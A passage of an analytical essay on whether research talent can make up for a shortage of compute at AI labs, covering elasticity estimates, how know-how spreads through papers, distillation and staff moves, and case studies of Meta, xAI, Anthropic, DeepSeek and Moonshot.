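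Research taste also makes up for missing compute only if the richer lab has less of it, and labs with many chips can usually pay more for researchers who have it. Researchers probably improve their judgement by seeing how experiments turn out, so a lab that runs fewer of them may develop good taste more slowly. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems are already better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will succeed.

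The ability to learn about large models from small experiments stretches compute in the same way. Whitfill and Wu include it in their experiments model as a multiplier called x. If a lab can reliably predict frontier results from tests at a thousandth of the scale, x is 1,000, and the lab can run 1,000 useful tests with the compute needed for one full-sized test. Scaling laws are the best-known tool for such predictions.

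Small tests may be enough to identify good ideas. The original transformer took only about 10¹⁹ operations to train, roughly an hour on one modern chip, and researchers could already see that it was better than its predecessors. But most of its advantage appeared only at much larger scale, so a lab with few chips can find a good idea and still misjudge how useful it will be.

### A lab with the same chips and worse staff

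*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) considers the reverse case, a lab with plenty of compute and too little talent. It compares two hypothetical companies. NormalCorp resembles a future frontier lab, with 4,000 researchers and engineers who have a year and 10 million H100 chips. SlowCorp has only 800 people, none better than the median at a frontier lab, and they have one week. It gets 500 million chips for that week, so total compute is the same.

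Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of the time, or about five weeks. They use the comparison to argue that if slower, fewer and weaker staff would hold back progress so much, automating research with faster, more numerous and better AI researchers should speed it up by a correspondingly large amount.

Their guess also helps to estimate σ. SlowCorp has a 250th of NormalCorp's working hours and the same compute. With equal weights, and ignoring the lower quality of its staff, it would achieve 34% of NormalCorp's research effort if σ were 2.58, about 6% if σ were 1 and less than 1% if σ were 0.5 (own calculations). A result of 10% or less therefore fits a σ of about 1.15 or below. Because σ is the same in both directions, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do badly because chips can't easily replace researchers should also doubt that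 researchers can easily replace chips.

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a version of this objection. A farm with a hundredth of the water would grow far less wheat, but one with 100 times the water would hardly grow more. Labs may likewise have balanced their staff and chips, so that cutting either would slow research a lot but adding more of either would help little. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt this matters much, because research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet and neither input seems to have become useless.

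That history is weaker evidence than it looks. One reader of the thought experiment replied that the number of near-frontier experiments may be what limits research, and that this number has barely grown because training runs grew along with the compute for research. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on this same question. Greenblatt and Lifland answer that small experiments should teach researchers a lot about larger models, and that a lab could train a smaller model and run more tests near its size.

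Other objections concern the set-up. People get less than a fiftieth of a year's work done in a week, because starting a project takes time, and Greenblatt and Lifland accept that this makes SlowCorp look worse than it should. Another reader pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher, more than present methods could use. Labs that had always worked with so few people would have automated far more of their experiments. SlowCorp would then still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps not ten times slower.

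The SlowCorp thought experiment is of limited use for valuing elite researchers because it changes time, staff numbers and staff quality at once. Changing only quality gives a smaller effect. If a lab kept the same number of staff and chips but lost its best people, and each experiment became half as informative, research effort would fall by 27% to 33% across the three elasticities (own calculation). That is a serious loss for a company in a race, but much smaller than SlowCorp's. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if labs had a tenth of their researchers, but this is a judgement that nobody has tested.

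### What researchers say holds them back

Researchers' own accounts provide some check on this modelling. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States in 2022 for *Resource Democratization* (2024). Asked about their most significant recent project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. With a doubled budget, 52% said they would first have hired researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would have bought compute.

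These results are now mainly of historical interest. The survey took place before ChatGPT came out, and two thirds of those who completed it worked at universities, where a doubled budget would not have paid for a frontier training run. Researchers without much compute also tend to choose questions that don't need it, so they seldom run out. Researchers may overstate how much talent matters because the idea flatters them.

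Some of the answers do suggest that compute limits research. About 43% of respondents had never turned down a project for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes had to revise one. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that ran the survey, found that the heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough and were more likely to make it their first spending priority. Staff at a frontier lab are much more like those heavy users than like the average respondent.

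Newer evidence comes from smaller groups. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about what could stop AI systems from doing research on their own. Interviewees named compute as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Survey answers behind the 2025 forecast AI 2027 imply that a lab with a fifth of the compute would find better algorithms about half as fast (an elasticity of about 0.43).

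Several of the 2026 interviewees also thought AI systems lacked creativity or research taste, but two of them said that coming up with ideas is easy and the bottleneck is telling good ones from bad. A lab can do that by using judgement or by running the experiment, so a shortage of chips makes it rely more on judgement.

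## Judging how fast know-how spreads between labs

Any number of labs can use the same idea at once, so a lead built on ideas shrinks as rivals learn them. A lead built on chips lasts until rivals can buy or rent as many, because two labs can't use the same chip at the same time.

How long a lab can keep an idea private limits how far that idea can make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose one lab makes every algorithmic advance in the field and its rivals copy each one six months later. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the inventor's methods stay about 1.7 times as efficient as its rivals'. If efficiency increases sixfold every year, they stay about 2.4 times as efficient. At these rates, the inventor would have to keep each advance private for 15 to 25 months to offset a tenfold shortage of chips (own calculations).

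Secrets in other industries rarely last that long. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals usually knew the details of a new product or process within about a year.

### Papers and open models

Every lab can read a published paper on the day it comes out. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, only five of which DeepSeek had developed. DeepSeek's true share is probably smaller, because developers tend to cite their own organisation's work.

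Anyone can read a published paper, but using it takes skilled staff and time. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta offered researchers a close copy, OPT-175B, two years later. Published code helped teams build such models. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* describes how often they relied on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's code for training large models. Sid Black of EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, called Megatron-LM very fast but frustrating and time-consuming to use.

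An open model spreads more know-how than a paper does. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify the model without knowing how to train one. They still don't learn the exact mix of training data or which experiments failed. Some of this know-how flows from China to the United States. According to Sequoia Capital, the American lab Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to start post-training its own model, Inkling.

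### Rebuilding a method from hints

Labs can also copy a method before its details are published. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 easily won the main contest for predicting protein shapes, but DeepMind had described only the outline of the system. In July 2021 a university team published its own version, RoseTTAFold, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021). On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute.

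The team did this in seven months, without any reported help from DeepMind staff. It was already one of the best in the field, having come second in the same contest. The code and a free server spread the method further, and within a month scientists had submitted more than 4,500 proteins, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *RoseTTAFold* (2021). Closing the last ten points of the gap with AlphaFold 2 took longer. Another academic project, OpenFold, matched it after DeepMind had published the full method and code.

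Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek and Alibaba showed reasoning models in November, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek released its finished model, R1, in January 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it took a tenth of o1's training compute. Epoch AI also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

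A successful release shows rivals which of their many ideas to devote compute to. Without it, they would have to run experiments to find out or rely on an elite researcher's judgment. Rivals can copy from such hints without anyone changing jobs, but they need people good enough to work out what the inventor left out.

These delays are all counted from the release date, which makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Buck points out in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that an early form of o1 existed by November 2023, so OpenAI kept it secret for ten months. R1 came 14 months after November 2023 (own calculation). OpenAI got most of its lead while rivals didn't know there was anything to copy.

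### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation transfers what a model can do without revealing how its developer built it. The original technique trained a small model on the probabilities that a larger one gave to every possible next word. Companies don't give customers those probabilities, so rivals train on the larger model's written answers instead.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models using about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. That is less than a three-thousandth of the text Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model (own calculation). The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of R1 with two of these models. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a science test on which guessing scores 25%.

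| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better than guessing on GPQA. Distilled models can therefore look much closer to the frontier on one test than they are in general.

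Chinese labs have distilled American models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on Olmo 3, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens.

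Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes a much larger number of exchanges to Alibaba alone, 151 million between May and July 2026. If they were as long as Lambert assumed, they contained 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens, up to a quarter of the text used to train the largest Llama 3 model (own calculation). The useful amount is probably much smaller, because exchanges with AI agents repeat a lot of text.

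The volume of distilled data doesn't measure how much it helped. The NSA, CISA and FBI argue in a joint September 2026 advisory that distillation is the core of six Chinese companies' AI development. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks it mainly helps at the start of post-training, particularly when a lab enters a new subject. The lab then still has to do a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts rather than from another model's answers. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as labs do more of this.

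The two sides also disagree about particular models. The agencies believe Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on it. Training the same model with and without the data would settle this, but nobody has published such a test. Anthropic found in its own research that fewer exchanges than the labs collected could bring significant gains, but it didn't publish the size of those gains.

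Both sides have interests in the dispute over distillation. American companies want governments to act against it, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI has made its own accusation against Moonshot. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Tian Feng, a former research head at the AI company SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times that distillation is a common industry technique and that Anthropic's complaints are meant to hold China back.

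Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. That suggests distillation saves time and that a lab can manage without it. But ByteDance is much richer than Moonshot or MiniMax, so a smaller company might find that harder.

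A lab can distill another lab's model without hiring anyone from that lab, but it still needs skilled people, because training on a particular model's answers can make the student model worse for reasons nobody predicted. Lambert adds that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one.

### Staff moves and conversation

Researchers who change employers take tacit knowledge with them. This is know-how that is hard to write down and moves mainly with people, such as how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. The sociologist Harry Collins studied an extreme case in the 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to build a new type of laser. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using published descriptions alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one.

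When a company gains knowledge by recruiting people who have it, economists call this "learning by hiring." Song, Almeida and Wu, in *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), followed engineers who left American semiconductor companies for foreign ones, and used patent citations to see whether the new employers built on the old ones' work. The new employers did so more when an engineer's expertise was far from what they already knew. Frontier labs know most of the same things, so they probably learn less from hiring each other's staff than a newcomer would.

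The average gains from hiring are modest. Stoyanov and Zubanov, in *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility* (2012), found that hiring from more productive companies raised an average Danish manufacturer's productivity by about 0.35% a year, with larger gains from more educated and skilled recruits. Knowledge can also flow back to the company a worker leaves. Kaiser, Kongsted and Rønde, in *Does the Mobility of R&D Labor Increase Innovation?* (2015), found that Danish companies obtained more patents after their research staff left for other companies that held patents, perhaps because former colleagues kept in touch.

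Frontier labs lose people steadily. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, calculated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At those rates, a group of 1,000 people loses 100 to 200 a year, or two to four a week (own calculation). The figures include staff outside research, and many leavers don't join a rival. Even so, a lab is unlikely to keep a secret for a year if hundreds of its people know it.

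Researchers also share know-how without changing jobs. Buck, an AI safety researcher, often hears about one lab from friends at another. He guesses that the information he would get from working inside a lab is worth about as much to him as knowing now what outsiders will know in two and a half months. He was judging its usefulness for safety, so commercial secrets may be worth more. A reader of his post thought that far more know-how passes between labs than from labs to the public. One example may be the better balance between model size and amount of training text, which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published it in 2022.

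Some AI companies have sued over staff moves. Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, and OpenAI a month later. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that the judge did not let xAI amend its complaint again. Scale AI, which sells training data, sued its rival Mercor in September 2025 over documents a departing employee had allegedly taken.

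The xAI ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it is weak evidence about whether any know-how moved. The case took almost nine months, longer than several labs needed to build a reasoning model after o1 came out. A company may therefore win such a case after the secret has lost most of its value.

### Whether copying can close a tenfold gap in compute

According to Epoch AI's April 2026 essay on labs with little compute, copying is likely to help rich and poor labs alike, because rich labs also read poorer labs' papers, study their open models and hire their staff. Even a lab that learned a new method on the day it was released would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept advancing.

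Distillation is the exception, because a lab that is behind gains more from it. The essay's guess of a several-fold saving is based partly on Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. It is also based on OpenAI's mini models, which may have several times fewer parameters than the originals. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

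Copying can help the lab with weaker methods more than its rival, even closing the whole gap in methods, but it can't close a gap in chips. Suppose the richer lab has ten times the compute and methods three times as efficient, so its effective compute is 30 times as large. If both labs learn everything the other knows, the poorer lab triples its efficiency and the richer lab gains little or nothing, leaving a tenfold gap (own example).

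The three-month delay doesn't always apply either, because a lab can add a post-training method to a model it has already pretrained, as DeepSeek did when it built R1 on DeepSeek-V3. The delay matters more for a new model design, which a lab has to build in from the start.

The essay also treats the compute that MiniMax and Z.ai use for experiments as a sign that copying isn't enough. But companies often need to do their own research to understand what others have found, an ability that the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called absorptive capacity in 1990. So we would also expect labs that copy a lot to use a lot of compute for experiments.

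The estimate for distillation is the most important and the least certain. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the scores of 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After accounting for compute and release date, they found that Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on data generated by stronger models, so part of its advantage probably came from distillation. This suggests that distillation reduces the compute needed by much more than several-fold, at least for small models on this kind of test.

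At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to training compute, which supports Epoch AI's conclusion. This share is probably too high because it depends on the best model's training compute having grown almost 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Based on its published size and training text, Llama 2 took about 8 × 10²³ operations, so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10²⁷, or 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for o1 (own calculations).

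Their estimate of shared progress is more useful here. Advances available to the whole field multiplied effective compute 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, a little over threefold a year (own calculation). The estimate for all progress in pretraining methods is also about threefold a year, which suggests that most of the progress in that period reached most developers. The shared-progress estimate doesn't cover reinforcement learning well, because few reasoning models had come out by then.

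We can also compare the essay's conclusion with how far followers actually trail. If effective compute grows 27-fold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is about eight months behind. If distillation shrinks that tenfold gap by a factor of three, the lab is about four months behind. If effective compute grows only tenfold a year, the lab is 12 months behind without distillation and about six months behind with it (own calculations).

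The measured delays fall in the same range. Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the delay at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The private tests are the better guide to general ability, and their results suggest that distillation has saved less than the public scores imply. The check is rough because open developers don't all have a tenth of the leaders' compute.

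### Secrecy and unreleased models

Labs can slow the spread by publishing less or by restricting who uses their models. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's size nor its training compute. But the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* argues that labs guard their secrets no better than ordinary software companies.

Keeping a model private hides its recipe and also makes the model harder for rivals to surpass. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models a race in which only some participants can see the best solution so far. They can improve it in small steps, while everyone else has to surpass something they can't observe. A lab that keeps its best model for internal use has this advantage for as long as it can delay the release. Buck notes that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and thinks labs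 now face too much competition to wait that long. A lab that pulled far ahead could do so again.

One lab's restrictions on its models do little to slow the spread of know-how if a rival sells something nearly as good. Anthropic kept its Mythos models from the public. Ruberry reports that Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill them by September 2026, but warned that month that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. Z.ai had other models to learn from. Anthropic says Z.ai had given up on extracting hacking skills from Claude Fable and turned to another American lab's leading model, because Z.ai's staff thought that model's safeguards were weaker.

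If every leading lab restricted its models, *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from Interconnected, predicts that followers would suffer only a temporary setback. Independent start-ups would suffer more than large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about methods. If labs kept more of their progress private, smaller developers would catch up more slowly, but would still catch up eventually unless shared progress stopped altogether.

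Know-how spread increasingly quickly until early 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* found that open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, about 16 months after its release. DeepSeek-V3 almost matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. Since early 2025 the gap seems to have widened a little. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was smallest when R1 was released in January 2025, and Epoch AI calculates an average gap of four months, up from three in its earlier calculation. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, also by Lambert, puts the gap at 6 to 18 months and considers it stable.

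A longer delay between closed and open models can have causes other than better-kept secrets. Open developers would also fall behind if they knew everything the leaders knew but had fewer chips. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that the delay could also grow if closed labs start training their models directly on user feedback. A rival could learn the method from a paper or a new recruit, but it would still need the users.

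## Comparing labs that had talent, compute or both

Some labs have had famous researchers but few chips, and others have had plenty of chips but lost the people who knew how to use them. Comparing them gives a rough check on the estimates from budgets, scaling laws and studies of star scientists. Their histories are harder to interpret than an experiment because nobody held the other inputs constant.

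For each case, it helps to compare what the lab had before, what changed, what followed and how long it took, and what else changed at the same time, which usually includes money. Timing can rule out some explanations. For example, a model that comes out two months after a star researcher arrives is mostly the work of people who were already there, because a new researcher has to run experiments and then wait for a training run to finish.

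### Meta

Meta had ample chips, but its models were disappointing. Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta would have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of the year, one of the largest stocks in the world. The Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 did not impress developers. Meta postponed the largest of them, Behemoth, and Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning it.

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Over the summer it made very large offers to researchers at rival labs. In October it cut about 600 jobs elsewhere in its AI division, so the division changed more in who worked there than in how many people it employed.

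Meta presented the new group's first model in April 2026 (*Introducing Muse Spark*) and announced an upgrade in July (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*). By early September, version 1.3 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent, and both were about three points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.1, according to *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently. In October Meta released its most capable models so far, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the overhaul began 14 months earlier, so the first model took about eight months.

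How close Meta came to the frontier depends on the test. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's general index, three points above GPT-6 Astra and two below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that index with a version that relies mainly on private questions or answers. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50 points. Muse Wonder Full therefore scored no more than 50, at least seven points below GPT-6 Astra, so it lost at least ten points relative to that model when the index changed (own calculation).

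Meta did better on price. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) reports that Muse Ember matches the best score of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, at about a third of the cost. A later ranking, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), found that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models that no cheaper model beat.

Meta was buying chips as well as hiring people. Its capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and it trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. A gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 high-end chips, assuming two kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling and networking (own calculation).

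Meta's comparison of two of its own models gives some evidence about the effect of compute. It tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on tasks like those it had trained them on, and on unfamiliar tasks. Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than Spark's results would have predicted. Meta attributes this to the larger, stronger pretrained model that Wonder Full started from. The two models came out within a few months of each other and presumably had much the same staff, so hiring can't explain much of the difference, though better data or methods still could.

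Meta also reorganised after an unusually bad model, so its next one would probably have been somewhat better anyway. The new researchers very likely helped, since Meta had had plenty of chips for years without getting this close to the leaders, but outsiders can't estimate how much of the improvement came from them. At least one of the most expensive recruits had left by September 2026.

### xAI

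Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 others, most of whom had worked at leading labs such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The company says it built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, initially with 100,000 chips, in 122 days in 2024 and doubled the number of chips in another 92 days. Its Grok 4 model led Artificial Analysis's index on release in July 2025. No lab had reached first place so soon after its founding, and xAI had both elite researchers and a large number of chips.

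Grok seems to have needed a lot of compute for its results. Grok 4 used around 5 × 10²⁶ operations by outside estimates, while most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶. Epoch AI suspects that both Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size.

xAI's co-founders then left, slowly at first and quickly in early 2026. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reported in late March that the last two had left, including Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI in February at a valuation of $250 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) quotes Musk's explanation that the company "was not built right first time around".

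By August 2026, Musk was telling the staff of Cursor that xAI had "fallen behind", according to anonymous insiders cited in Pearl (2026), *Not ‘Used to Losing’*. SpaceX had just bought Cursor, which makes coding software, for $60 billion, nearly a quarter of the value it had put on xAI six months before (own calculation). The price covered Cursor's customers and its data on how programmers work as well as its engineers. In October, no xAI model was among the six leaders on Artificial Analysis's new index. In November, The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported about 60 more departures, this time layoffs.

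Losing its best people may have caused xAI to fall behind, but people also leave labs that are already slipping. The sale to SpaceX also gave the founders valuable shares and a natural moment to leave. Musk blamed bad organisation, which could have caused both the departures and the weak models.

Meta and xAI are still worth comparing because both had far more chips than most labs. Between mid-2025 and autumn 2026, Meta gained star researchers and its results improved, while xAI lost star researchers and its results got worse. But Meta started from an unusually bad result and xAI from an unusually good one, so we would expect some movement in those directions even if nobody had changed jobs.

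### Anthropic and the lab its founders left

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the start of 2021 with expertise but no chips. Among them were Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked out the scaling laws at OpenAI, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper.

Anthropic, then a new company, raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022. It released Claude in March 2023, and Amazon and Google promised it several billion dollars later that year. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, its first model that many testers rated above GPT-4, by then a year old. So a group with some of the best people in the field took about three years to catch up, and did so after the large investments had begun. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first.

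Anthropic's efficiency is the best sign that its people made a difference. Most of its 2026 models used much less training compute than the trend suggests. But Anthropic was always well funded by Chinese standards. In 2025 it spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI.

After the 2021 departures, OpenAI still had its chips, its code and most of its staff, and it released ChatGPT within two years. In 2024 its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, co-founder John Schulman and chief technology officer Mira Murati all resigned within five months, but in November 2026 it still had the second-best model on Artificial Analysis's index. The 2021 departures probably did OpenAI more harm than losing a few months of research, because they created its strongest rival. Studies of what happens after star scientists die can't measure this kind of loss, because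 it comes from researchers leaving to start a competing lab.

### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Two of those who resigned in 2024 started their own companies. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. By April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, and it reportedly had only about 20 employees, or about $1.6 billion per employee (own calculation). It had raised about $3 billion by late 2025.

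Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that Safe Superintelligence's funding buys more research than it seems to, because the larger labs use most of their chips to serve customers and spread the rest over many projects. He is right that total budgets exaggerate the gap, but OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 alone, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total.

Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, plans to build a safe superintelligence before it sells any product, so outsiders can learn almost nothing about its progress from its absence from public rankings. Investors' confidence in the company is the only public measure, and it rests on Sutskever's earlier work.

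Murati's company, Thinking Machines, does sell products. She founded it in February 2025, hired Schulman as chief scientist and raised $2 billion that July. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers adapt open models made by others. It later built its own model, Inkling, with some help from a Chinese open model. No model from either start-up was among the six leaders in October 2026.

Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines have both lost founders to richer rivals. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines and the target of Meta's billion-dollar offer, also joined Meta that year. Two more co-founders of Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI in January 2026. A small lab with famous staff has trouble keeping them when large labs can offer more money and chips.

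It may be too early to judge Safe Superintelligence, which was two and a half years old in December 2026, or Thinking Machines, which was not yet two. Anthropic needed three years to catch up. Catching up has become more expensive, though. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training frontier models was growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the equivalent of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first two funding rounds would be nearly $10 billion by 2025, about five times what Thinking Machines raised that year (own calculation).

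### DeepSeek

People who argue that talent can beat compute usually cite DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng, who runs a Chinese hedge fund, founded it in 2023, and the fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted sales. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, many of them weaker versions made for China. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 chips for about two months. That is about 4% of SemiAnalysis's estimate (own calculation), so DeepSeek could have run many other experiments.

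DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3, took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the number of days between its release and that of the first closed model to reach the same score on a single index. R1 was 130 days behind (a little over four months). If effective compute grows 27-fold a year, a lab with a tenth of the compute would be about eight months behind, so R1's lag was roughly half what the difference in compute predicts (own calculation).

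Good research explains some of DeepSeek's success. Epoch AI cites two of its methods as signs of great research taste. One, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. The other, GRPO, is a simpler way to do reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had OpenAI's example to follow, and it may have distilled rivals' models.

DeepSeek has fallen further behind the leading models. In April 2026 its V4 Pro scored 52, against 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In October, on a new and harder index, its best model, V4.1 Flash, scored 32, 26 points behind the leader and below even Claude Haiku 5.5. Part of the drop comes from the change of index, and the name Flash suggests a small model, so the real decline is probably smaller.

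*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by the policy researchers Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, traces the careers of the 223 people who signed DeepSeek's first five research papers, using records of their papers, citations and employers. The Hoover Institution and Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI published it in April 2025. Only 24% of the 223 had ever had an American affiliation, and most of those had stayed just one year. *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, a shorter 2025 brief by Zegart and Johnston, adds that nearly all the researchers had trained in China and that more than half had never left the country to study or work.

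A June update by the Hoover Institution (2026) covers seven papers and 356 authors. Among the 271 whose careers could be traced, 53.5% had spent them entirely at Chinese institutions. Depending on the careers of the other 85, the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41% to 65% (own calculations).

Thirty-one people signed all seven papers. The same number had signed all five a year earlier, so the core team has apparently stayed together. Foreign experience may matter more in this group, because only ten of the 31 are known to have spent their whole careers in China. The 80 authors with American affiliations were the most cited in the pool.

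The 2025 study used citations to argue that DeepSeek's success did not come from inexperienced people. Members of the core team averaged over 1,500 citations each. But the Hoover Institution puts the median at roughly 700, so a few highly cited members pulled up the average. The median then rose to 1,200 in a year, in part because other researchers quickly built on the work DeepSeek published in 2025. Citations counted after a success are partly a result of it, so they are a poor measure of the ability that produced it.

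DeepSeek relied on elite researchers, so its example does not show that a lab can do without them. It found them in a pool that American labs had mostly not hired from, and it paid them less. Epoch AI puts pay for a junior researcher there at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, against about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. If the core team did stay together while the company slipped, the cause was something other than losing its top researchers.

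### Moonshot

Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, gets less attention than DeepSeek but had better results by December 2026. Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua University and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, founded it with two others in 2023. Nobody seems to have traced its employees' careers as the Hoover and Stanford studies did for DeepSeek, but it has only a few hundred employees, according to press reports.

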